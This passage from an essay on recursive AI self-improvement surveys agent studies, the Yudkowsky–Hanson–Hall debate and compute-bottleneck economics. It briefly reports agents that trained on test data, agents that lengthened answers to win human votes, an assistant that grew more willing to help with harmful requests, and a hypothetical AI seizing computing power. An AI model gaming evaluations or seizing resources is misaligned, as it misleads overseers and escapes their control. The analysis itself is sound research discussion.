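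The agents may have performed below their ability. Experiments used 70 to 90 percent of the money in most runs, probably because the agents had constant access to so many chips. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the agents' largest speedup. The study also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens.

A more serious limitation is that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, all of which were out by the time The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed this out. Newer models have done better on other tasks. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models with human experts on AI research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money, and the experts never became the better value within the budgets tested. These results may not carry over to the speedrun, which had already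 had two years of competitive effort spent on it, unlike most research tasks. But nobody seems to have published a run of these newer models on the speedrun, so the small gains from July are a poor guide to what agents can do there now.

### Agents that train other models

Besides speeding up training scripts, agents now carry out post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into a useful assistant. The agent chooses the data, writes the training code, runs it and tests the resulting model.

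In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, a study led by Tsinghua University, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by language-model agents to improve a small model on one of seven benchmarks, each with ten hours and one chip. The agents fixed their own bugs, adjusted settings and raised the average score on every benchmark, but they almost never changed their overall approach. Lim and colleagues counted a change of training algorithm, data source or training stages as a new strategy, and found one in only 74 of 3,557 steps (2.1 percent) from one training run to the next.

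The strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually started by training all of a model's weights on example answers. Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, usually trained only a small part. The agents mostly kept adjusting their initial approach even when scores stayed close to zero, as they did on problems from a hard mathematics contest.

To find out why, Lim and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent to assess their results. With this help, the agents closed 75.1 percent of the gap between the untrained model and its developer's finished version, up from 48.6 percent without it. They followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details but none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. More computing didn't help much. On the mathematics contest,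 about 14 million extra tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) led to one more correct answer, which could have been luck.

A single instruction from the researchers to switch to a particular strategy made more difference. They restarted a finished run from a point partway through and gave the agent this instruction. It carried out the new strategy without trouble and beat the original run on all three benchmarks they tried, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked it to reconsider, it kept its existing plan every time.

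This looks like the kind of bottleneck that stopped earlier programs. The agents could improve almost everything within a strategy, but they kept the same strategy, even though nothing in the setup prevented them from changing it. The evidence for this explanation is limited. The follow-up experiments used one small model and three runs for each setup, and the researchers chose when to switch strategies and what to switch to. They also tried newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but these either gave erratic results or trained on the test data, so the study doesn't show whether newer models get stuck in the same way.

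*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment from autumn 2026, used current models and gave them more time. Each of ten agents trained the same 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model for six days, using up to 1,000 chip-hours. All ten produced a working assistant. GPT-6 Astra produced the best one, which closed a median of 76 percent of the gap to Nvidia's own finished version across 12 benchmarks. In blind comparisons, people rated the two about equally after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting.

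Using more computing did not guarantee a better result. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 chip-hours, yet people preferred the assistant it trained to two others whose trainers had each used about 1,000 chip-hours.

In a second stage, each agent received the votes that people had cast on its assistant and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to Nvidia's version in the adjusted ratings, but benchmark scores barely changed, with the median gain closing two percentage points of the gap to Nvidia's version. The changes in ratings and benchmark scores were unrelated. Some agents had encouraged longer answers, which voters tended to prefer. The typical answer from the assistant that gained most in the ratings grew from 61 tokens to 508. The adjustment should remove most of the benefit of length, but perhaps not all. Another assistant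 became much more willing to help with harmful requests, which the agents' instructions had not mentioned.

The second stage improved the assistants but not the agents that trained them. Producing a good model did not make GPT-6 Astra better at training models, and none of the ten assistants trained a successor.

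## The view that narrow systems lacked a general ability

One view is that all these programs stalled because the part that looked for improvements wasn't intelligent enough to keep finding them. When EURISKO needed a new way to write its rules, Lenat's team came up with one. On this view, a system with abilities as general as theirs would have done so itself, and above some level of generality self-improvement would keep going. Yudkowsky and Hall both defend versions of this view, but they disagree about what that level is and what would happen above it.

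### What EURISKO was missing

Yudkowsky set out his version in blog posts from late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He considered EURISKO more recursive than people or natural selection, because it could change even the rules that changed its rules. It still "ran out of steam", he thought, because its changes were either blind or produced by some simple rule, and so led to too few further changes.

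He argued that EURISKO lacked "insight", meaning knowledge about a whole class of problems that makes all of them much easier to solve. His main example is calculus, which made a wide range of physics problems easier without requiring a separate trick for each. Natural selection has almost no insight of this kind and mostly works through small variations on existing designs.

EURISKO loosened the preliminary test in its rule H12, ran the new version, and found from its statistics that the change was useless. A programmer who understood that the test was there to rule out irrelevant cases quickly could have predicted this without running anything.

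Hanson replied that Lenat had blamed a shortage of knowledge, and that Yudkowsky hadn't explained what was wrong with that explanation. The two explanations overlap, since insight is a kind of knowledge, but they suggest different remedies. Lenat had people type facts into Cyc. Yudkowsky thought this would achieve nothing without better algorithms, and even a Moon-sized computer running Cyc would not have worried him. Large language models suggest that both were partly right. The models needed an enormous amount of knowledge, but they acquired it through a general learning method rather than manual entry.

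### The argument that a loop must stall or take off

Yudkowsky expected a system that could redesign itself either to "flatline" or to take off within weeks or hours. He thought progress at a pace people could follow was very unlikely. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection worked on brains at a roughly constant rate, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace up to the human level.
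2. Human brains have changed little in the last ten thousand years, yet knowledge and technology have grown exponentially or slightly faster.
3. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would connect these two processes, because its discoveries would improve the mind that makes the discoveries.
4. A process that feeds back into itself like this will die out or keep speeding up, unless its returns diminish at exactly the right rate.
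5. So a self-improving AI will almost certainly stall or take off.

For the first step, Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are also only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. But evolution is a blind search, and Yudkowsky concedes that an intelligent designer might make the easy improvements first and then face diminishing returns. He answers that there is no obvious reason for the easy improvements to run out at the human level. That is a good argument that the limit on an AI's ability is high, but we can't infer from it how quickly an AI would approach that limit.

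The fourth step is the weakest. Yudkowsky compares the feedback to a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives $10 in total after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth. In general, feedback replaces an equation in which growth depends only on time with one in which it depends on the level already reached. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could solve such equations to describe a real AI, but a simple one is enough to test the logic. Suppose a system's ability *A* grows at the rate

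d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ᵖ

where *c* sets the overall speed and *p* measures how much greater ability helps with further progress. Starting from *A* = 1, with *c* at 0.5 per year, every version begins by improving at 50 percent a year.

| Value of *p* | Ability after 2 years | After 4 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
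| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | – |

When *p* is 0.5, the system keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. The same is true for every value between 0 and 1, so feedback can produce an outcome between stalling and taking off without *p* having to take one particular value.

Yudkowsky has a better argument for doubting that the pace would be human, which is that nothing ties *c* to the speed at which people work. Computer chips in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. If *c* were 0.5 per week instead of per year, the system with *p* at 0.5 would become 36 times as able in 20 weeks. That would look to people like a takeoff, even though its growth was slowing. The argument works only if thinking speed sets the pace, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, testing accounted for most of the cost.

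Yudkowsky also allows that a stalled system might start improving again with more computing power. He imagines an AI that would need 50 years to make the improvements it has identified, and that then rents or seizes thousands of times more computing power. Each later improvement would run on all of the new hardware, so it might lead to more improvements than it would have before.

### Hall's universal level of learning

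Hall hypothesized that learning has a threshold like the one in computing. A computer with a few basic operations can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, while simpler machines can't, however long they run. Above the learning threshold, which Hall calls "universality", a program could improve itself without limit. If he is right, the "bootstrap fallacy" correctly describes every program people had built, but not every possible program.

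Universality is different from both human-level ability and speed. People might be able to build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI might be able to build another, without either being able to build a more capable one. Hall estimated that ten years of hardware progress would make a human-level AI a thousand times faster, enough to write a book in two or three hours and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But the faster AI might still face the same limits on what it could learn.

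Hall gives three main arguments against universality:

- **Animals.** Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they work on it. People also learn in fixed phases, as with language, and may have a ceiling of their own.
- **Experience.** Early AI programs either learned from experience within one narrow area or were general but had to be programmed with what they "learned".
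- **Inductive bias.** Every learner needs some built-in preference for certain conclusions, or it could never generalise from examples. A stronger bias makes learning faster, but restricts what the system can learn.

The argument from bias is the most serious because it applies to any possible learner. For example, AlphaGo Zero's network learned quickly partly because its design suited a board, and the same design would be of little use for writing an essay.

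On the other side, Hall points to the large difference between humans and their closest relatives. Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, but their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Hall thinks a general, unlimited learning ability would explain the difference. But he notes that nobody knows whether Neanderthals had language, which might also explain much of it. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison with chimpanzees but thinks it only weakly suggests a threshold, because many separate changes could have occurred over five million years.

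Hall is most convinced by an argument about science as a whole. A single scientist has a limited memory, dies, and may become too set in one way of thinking. The scientific community can try many biases until somebody finds one that fits, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. Hall sees no upper limit on what science can learn, so he concludes that universality is possible, that the scientific community has it, and that a machine that imitated a scientific community would have it too.

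This is a good answer to the argument from bias, but it doesn't show that science improves itself without limit. Science has also grown because societies trained more scientists and gave them more money, so we can't infer from its record how far it would have advanced through better methods alone.

Hall's conclusion was less dramatic than Yudkowsky's. He suspected that the average person falls just below universality, and that unlimited self-improvement would require a whole community of AIs as able as research scientists. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than others. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. Programming has since become one of the things language models do best, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay but doesn't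 affect his argument that a community is necessary.

### From von Neumann's barrier to an introspection threshold

The idea of a threshold goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s, he noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and can evolve into more complex forms. He proposed that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves, in a process that "can become explosive". Hall calls this threshold the "complexity barrier" and says von Neumann studied self-reproduction because he was looking for a way past it.

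Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then follows the instructions on one tape to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other tape to it. Because the machine copies the tape as well as following it, the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. If a random change to the tape adds a useful part, the machine's descendants inherit it.

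This proves that a machine can build another as complex as itself, but not that the new machine will be better. In nature, improvement also depends on selection, which removes the many harmful changes.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues propose introspection as an equivalent threshold for self-improving AI. They define it as a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the results to choose what to change. Introspection in this computational sense doesn't require consciousness.

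Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, there is some program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). In effect, a program can obtain and use its own source code. They choose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program does this to itself.

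They prove three main results about such programs:

- **Every program is reachable.** Some finite series of self-modifications leads from the starting program to any other program, and no part of the original is permanently protected. But the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a procedure that works through all possible strings of text. It shows that a better program is somewhere within reach, not that the system would find it or recognise it.
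- **A self-description is necessary.** A finite system that can make any change to itself must contain a description of itself and a means of reading it. The proof assumes that nobody supplies the system with its own code and that the system computes every change itself.
- **No perfect evaluator exists.** No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible successor, whether it meets a given standard of performance. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by judging programs only on a limited simulation.

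The first result also supports Lenat's decision to prevent EURISKO from modifying part of its own code, since no safeguard is secure in a program that can rewrite all of its code.

The central claim, that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, remains a conjecture. The second result comes closest to supporting it, but its assumptions rule out most real systems. For example, a coding agent can read its code from a disk, and engineers can give it the training script for its successor. Zhang and colleagues correctly reply that such a system isn't fully autonomous, but gains can compound without full autonomy. A system may also improve a great deal without being able to make every possible change to itself.

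One paper concludes that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", but the evidence it reviews is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour, which suggests the first model has some private access to its own workings. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on judgements about language and found no such advantage. Models also have far more weights than they could read at once.

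### Which abilities were missing

Yudkowsky's and Hall's arguments, together with the stalled programs, suggest that a general improver would need five abilities, though neither writer gives a complete list.

| Missing ability | Example | How people made up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Forming new representations | Samuel's checkers program could not invent new terms | Samuel replaced its weighted sum with tables |
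| Learning from little data | AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run | DeepMind supplied enough chips to play them in three days |
| Carrying lessons across fields | AlphaZero's chess training did not help it learn shogi | DeepMind trained a new network from random weights |
| Choosing goals | The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its benchmark | Researchers chose the benchmark in advance |
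| Modelling its own workings | EURISKO could not predict the effects of changing a rule | Lenat checked the results and deleted bad rules |

Yudkowsky expected such abilities to arrive at roughly the same time. He thought, for example, that a system with human-like skill at biology research would need a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. An AI with that skill alone would be like an economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

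Evidence from language models partly supports this view. These models became skilled at programming along with many other things, and they can apply what they learned in one field to another. But the abilities involved in self-improvement have not all arrived together. The agents that Lim and colleagues studied could easily carry out a new training strategy when told to, but almost never switched to one on their own. If these abilities continue to arrive separately, self-improvement may strengthen gradually, without a single threshold.

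The list is also weak as an explanation because it was made in hindsight. After any program stalls, one can find something people do that the program didn't. To show that the missing ability caused the stall, someone would have to supply it and see whether the program kept improving. Lim and colleagues did a small version of this. They improved an agent's results by giving it a new strategy partway through a run, but they didn't test whether it would then find the next strategy itself.

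### Why people have not improved themselves explosively

The most obvious objection is that if generality were enough for recursive self-improvement, humans should already have achieved it. People have general intelligence and have studied learning for centuries, but nobody has become steadily more intelligent by working out how to become more intelligent.

Yudkowsky replies that people can improve their knowledge, tools and methods, but can't redesign the part that matters, the circuits in their brains, which they can't even observe by introspection. He discusses Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The tools helped somewhat, but they didn't change his team's brains. If each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, Yudkowsky writes, "we would have had a situation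 on our hands". People also can't copy their brains, while a company can run a trained model on as many computers as it can afford.

Hall, by contrast, thinks humanity has been improving itself all along through science, in a process that is exponential but slow relative to a human lifetime. Hanson similarly asks why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when earlier inventions also made later ones easier.

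In his reply, Yudkowsky explains why people haven't gone through runaway self-improvement, but he doesn't show that an AI would. EURISKO could edit itself but had little general ability, and people, who do have general ability, can't edit themselves. There is no clear past case of a system with both, so we can't tell from history whether such a system would improve itself this way.

Developers can copy language models freely and change any of their weights, but nobody understands the weights well enough to redesign a model by editing them directly. In practice, a model improves its successor by changing the data or the training code, and someone then has to run the training. This is much slower than the direct rewriting that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

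Copying is therefore the more useful advantage for now, but Yudkowsky's reasoning suggests it has limits. He points out that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not the same as one scientist who has read and understood everything. If one copy of a model lacks an ability, all of them may lack it. Hall is more confident that adding members helps, but his community succeeds because its members have different biases, which identical copies would not have.

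### What would count against this view

Yudkowsky named some outcomes that would contradict his account. In one, a self-modifying AI starts out stupid, improves itself to the level of a very smart person, and then stops. In another, programmers push an AI past the human level, but it never comes to understand its own workings and keeps improving smoothly. He also said it would count somewhat against his account if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it still couldn't do AI theory, which he described as being able to rewrite a standard AI textbook. He expected the real takeoff to begin once an AI could do AI theory.

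Progress in language models seems to have been smoother than he expected. People did most of the work of improving them. Models now help with AI research and even beat human experts on some tasks, but this has not led to rapid self-improvement. That is evidence against a sharp threshold at the point where an AI becomes useful for AI research. It doesn't refute him, because the models' abilities are uneven and they may still lack something essential to AI theory.

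This view is hard to test because its supporters can explain any stall by saying the system wasn't general enough. To test it, researchers need to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of resources or of improvements left to find. They could give people and an AI the same starting point, tools and budget. If the AI stalls while the people keep improving the system, the AI lacks some ability that the people have. If both stall at about the same point, more human-like generality would not have helped.

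METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun came close to this test. METR roughly estimated that people would have achieved more than the agents for the same money. This suggests the agents fell short partly because of their own limitations, since people could still find improvements. If a newer agent matched the best contributors across many such projects, and both its gains and theirs still died out, a lack of general ability would be a poor explanation.

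## The view that some scarce input always limits the loop

Another explanation for the stalls is that progress needs many inputs at once, and each program improved only one or two of them. AlphaGo Zero's network got better during training, but its design, training method and chips did not. If this is right, a general system would improve for longer, but would eventually run short of something it couldn't improve fast enough, such as computing power, data or contact with the world. Hanson, Lambert and the AI researcher François Chollet defend versions of this view, though they emphasise different shortages.

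### Hanson on tools and knowledge

Hanson thinks ability accumulates as many separate tools and a great deal of knowledge, with no single insight supplying most of it. On this view, a system that rapidly improves one tool gains little overall. EURISKO is a good example because people had to type in the basic concepts of every new field.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company whose tools all helped to improve one another. He accepted that such bursts of mutual improvement happen, but argued that they usually end quickly. He counted at most three in human history that were big and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

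On Overcoming Bias, the blog that hosted the debate, a commenter named Goetz argued that knowledge speeds up its own growth only when it spreads into new fields. Within one field, he thought, returns are logarithmic, so if one step of progress takes ten times the effort, two steps take a hundred times. He therefore expected an AI that studied only how to improve itself to slow down soon. He gave the example of computer chips, which had needed exponentially growing investment to keep improving. But another commenter pointed out that the number of components on a chip had doubled faster than the investment had, which looks like increasing returns. Whether chips support Goetz's view depends on how one measures progress.

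Language models have already learned much of what people have written down. Hanson's argument now applies mostly to what they learn next, because that knowledge has to come from experiments or real-world use, and both take time.

### Chollet on the limits outside the mind

Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and that most of this intelligence is stored in civilisation, not in individual brains. A gifted mathematician born 20,000 years ago, for example, would have had no written mathematics to build on.

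In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process. He expects no explosion, however, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science, which has used exponentially more people and money while, in his view, advancing at a roughly steady rate. If that is right, a self-improving AI that had to supply its own research effort would slow down.

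MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) disputed the essay. Chollet's argument about the environment does seem to prove too little, because it shows that a mind needs outside resources but not that those resources are nearly used up. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go and some chips to get far beyond human play. The argument from science is better, but it depends on how one compares discoveries from different centuries, and there is no agreed scale for that.

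### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in 2026, is the most concrete version of this view. He agrees that models have become central to building their successors, and expects them to automate much of the engineering and then basic research, such as tuning settings and running small experiments. But he thinks runaway improvement requires a loop that is closed, makes larger gains each time and loses no efficiency. He expects losses to break all three conditions, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He describes three sources of loss.

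Lambert's first argument is that automated research is too narrow. An agent can lower one error score, but a good researcher has to make many ideas work together and improve many measures at once. He estimates that over 90 percent of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. By that estimate, most of the work remained even after the best agent in RSI Arena closed about three-quarters of the gap to Nvidia's version. Lambert saw an earlier wave of enthusiasm for automated machine learning during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, and it never changed the work he did.

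The second source of loss is that each extra agent adds less than the one before. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that in METR's speedrun study, the agents' gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. They compare this to picking apples, where an agent quickly takes all the fruit it can reach. The study is imperfect evidence about adding agents, because METR gave one agent more money instead, and newer models may find further improvements. If models could assign tasks well, human supervision would no longer be the limit, but copies would still tend to propose similar ideas.

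The third source of loss is organisational, and Lambert considers it minor. People decide which projects get a company's computing power, and he doubts that they will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of it to use entirely on their own.

### The arithmetic of a partly automated job

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and an AI learns to do 90 of them instantly. The project still takes 10 hours, so it runs 10 times faster. Making the AI even better at its 90 hours of work changes nothing. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If an AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

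1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

| Share of the work automated | Speedup if AI is 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this argument about the last 5 percent, which might be taste, creativity, bureaucracy or anything else that takes human time. The table also shows that going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the limit tenfold, so a loop that keeps automating new tasks keeps raising its own limit.

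### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a self-improving system. Suppose training a model involves two processes, both necessary, whose computing costs add up. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

AI can improve only *A*₂. In this example, training takes 100 days at first, 90 on the process that AI can improve and 10 on the other. If *A* starts at 1, *A*₁ is 10 and *A*₂ is about 1.11. The table shows what happens as *A*₂ keeps doubling.

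| Doublings of *A*₂ | Days on the process AI improves | Days on the other process | Total days | Overall efficiency, *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 10 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Limit | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first doubling makes training 82 percent faster, but the eighth makes it only 3 percent faster. If a more efficient system is also better at finding improvements, the loop is strong at first and may well accelerate, but it then fades even though the AI is as good at its speciality as ever. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

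A spurt can also end because the process has a limit. For example, if a kernel already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, no discovery can make it more than twice as efficient.

The model can be applied to METR's speedrun study. Most of the money there went on experiments, so if the agents' thinking had cost nothing, the same budget would typically have bought only 11 to 43 percent more experiments. By this measure, the agents were already close to the bottom of the table.

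But the input that takes up most of the spending isn't necessarily the bottleneck. METR doubted that cheaper experiments would have raised the agents' best result, which suggests that the agents were also short of good ideas. A better researcher chooses better experiments and so needs fewer of them. The model leaves out this effect because it treats the two costs as separate.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

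The evidence on this question comes mainly from economics, where the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, σ is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of computing to staff when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and with computing fixed, even an unlimited supply of researchers could raise research output only up to some limit.

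Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected staff numbers, wages and computing prices for various years between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, and fitted two models to the same data:

- **Total computing.** The first model counts all the computing power a laboratory uses for research. It gives σ = 2.58, so researchers and computing are strong substitutes.
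- **Near-frontier experiments.** The second counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs perfect complements.

The results conflict because one model uses the price of a unit of computing and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. These prices can move in opposite directions. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest AI models come to need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. The laboratories were spending a growing share of their research money on computing. If the relevant price was that of a unit of computing, which was falling, they were switching to the cheaper input, which is substitution. If it was that of a full-size experiment,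 which rose faster than wages, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

The data can't settle whether research needs experiments near full size. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was a third of training computing at every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, rather than observing it directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results, especially the second.

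The first result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, the first model's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, although they say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar answers. The lower estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so it is too close to 1 to show whether the two inputs are substitutes or complements.

Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly vary the labour and computing power each team gets and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

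### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments on algorithms offer separate evidence that size matters. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing innovations from a small modern model one at a time. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for those they couldn't test still left the total under 100 times.

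Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less computing than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. When they extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

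This could limit a self-improvement loop in two ways. If computing power stopped growing, many algorithmic gains might stop too. And a laboratory that tests ideas only on small models, no matter how clever its AI researchers are, might discard an architecture as important as the Transformer because its advantage at that scale looks too small.

This is a long extrapolation, though, because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The study also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023. Progress at a fixed small size has been faster than these results might suggest. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 over seven years. The two figures measure different things, because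 Gundlach and colleagues counted only calculations, while training time also falls when the same calculations run faster on a chip.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more computing power each year. With a fixed supply, they would have had reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. If so, the historical record understates what a loop with fixed computing power could achieve. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms are left to find.

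### Harder ideas and limited data

Ideas themselves may become scarce. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues showed in 2020 that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The basic reason, Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is that each idea can be found only once. For instance, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and data, so they can't make those gains again.

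This problem differs from a shortage of computing because each step takes more effort than the last, even if no particular input runs out. That doesn't by itself show that the loop dies out, since a more able system also brings more research effort to the next step. Similarly, the NanoGPT contributors felt that their growing skill had made up for the scarcity of good ideas.

A third candidate for the limit is data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argued in 2025 that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers have filtered the text used in early training more carefully and spent heavily on examples and exercises for later training. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, while AI systems could help create more material for later training. Gundlach and colleagues' literature review gives some reason to doubt Millidge's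 claim. In a large comparison, most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though the creators of one newer collection claimed a tenfold gain.

The data limit is probably weakest where a program can check answers, as in Absolute Zero, which wrote its own coding puzzles. It is harder to avoid where the useful information comes from people or the physical world. Technologik argues that companies need to deploy their models widely, in part because use generates this kind of data, and the pace of deployment depends on customers, courts and regulators.

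### Ways around a shortage

Critics of this view reply that a capable system would use less of whatever was scarce. The tenfold limit for a job that is 90 percent automated assumes that every project needs as much human work as before. Extra work on the automated tasks might reduce that need, as when a thorough analysis makes a decision easier. In Tadepalli's model, the most that unlimited AI labour can do is multiply research output by

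(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can perform and σ now measures how well one task substitutes for another. When σ is 0 and α is 90 percent, this gives the familiar factor of 10. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, it gives about 370. The model leaves out computing for experiments, so it answers only the worry about human labour.

A scarce input may also become more productive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu answer that if useful experiments must be close to the size of the best models, the number a laboratory can run stays the same, because better algorithms improve those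 models by the same proportion.

Small experiments might replace large ones. Whitfill and Wu note that if researchers can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed ratio would not remove the bottleneck. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from ever smaller experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such predictions are hardest for the discoveries that matter most.

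People sometimes find a different way around a bottleneck. Technologik's example is the Indian pharmaceutical industry, which got around Western research bottlenecks in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to make drugs. But this took years of trial, regulation and adjustment. A loop that has to find a new way around each bottleneck may keep going, but slowly.

Even an unavoidable limit might come late. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing of about 0.83, which makes them complements. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would still speed up software progress about 30-fold. The limit is very sensitive to σ. If researchers and computing have equal weight in the production function and progress is proportional to research output, the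 maximum speedup is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Maximum speedup with computing fixed |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.9 | About 500 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

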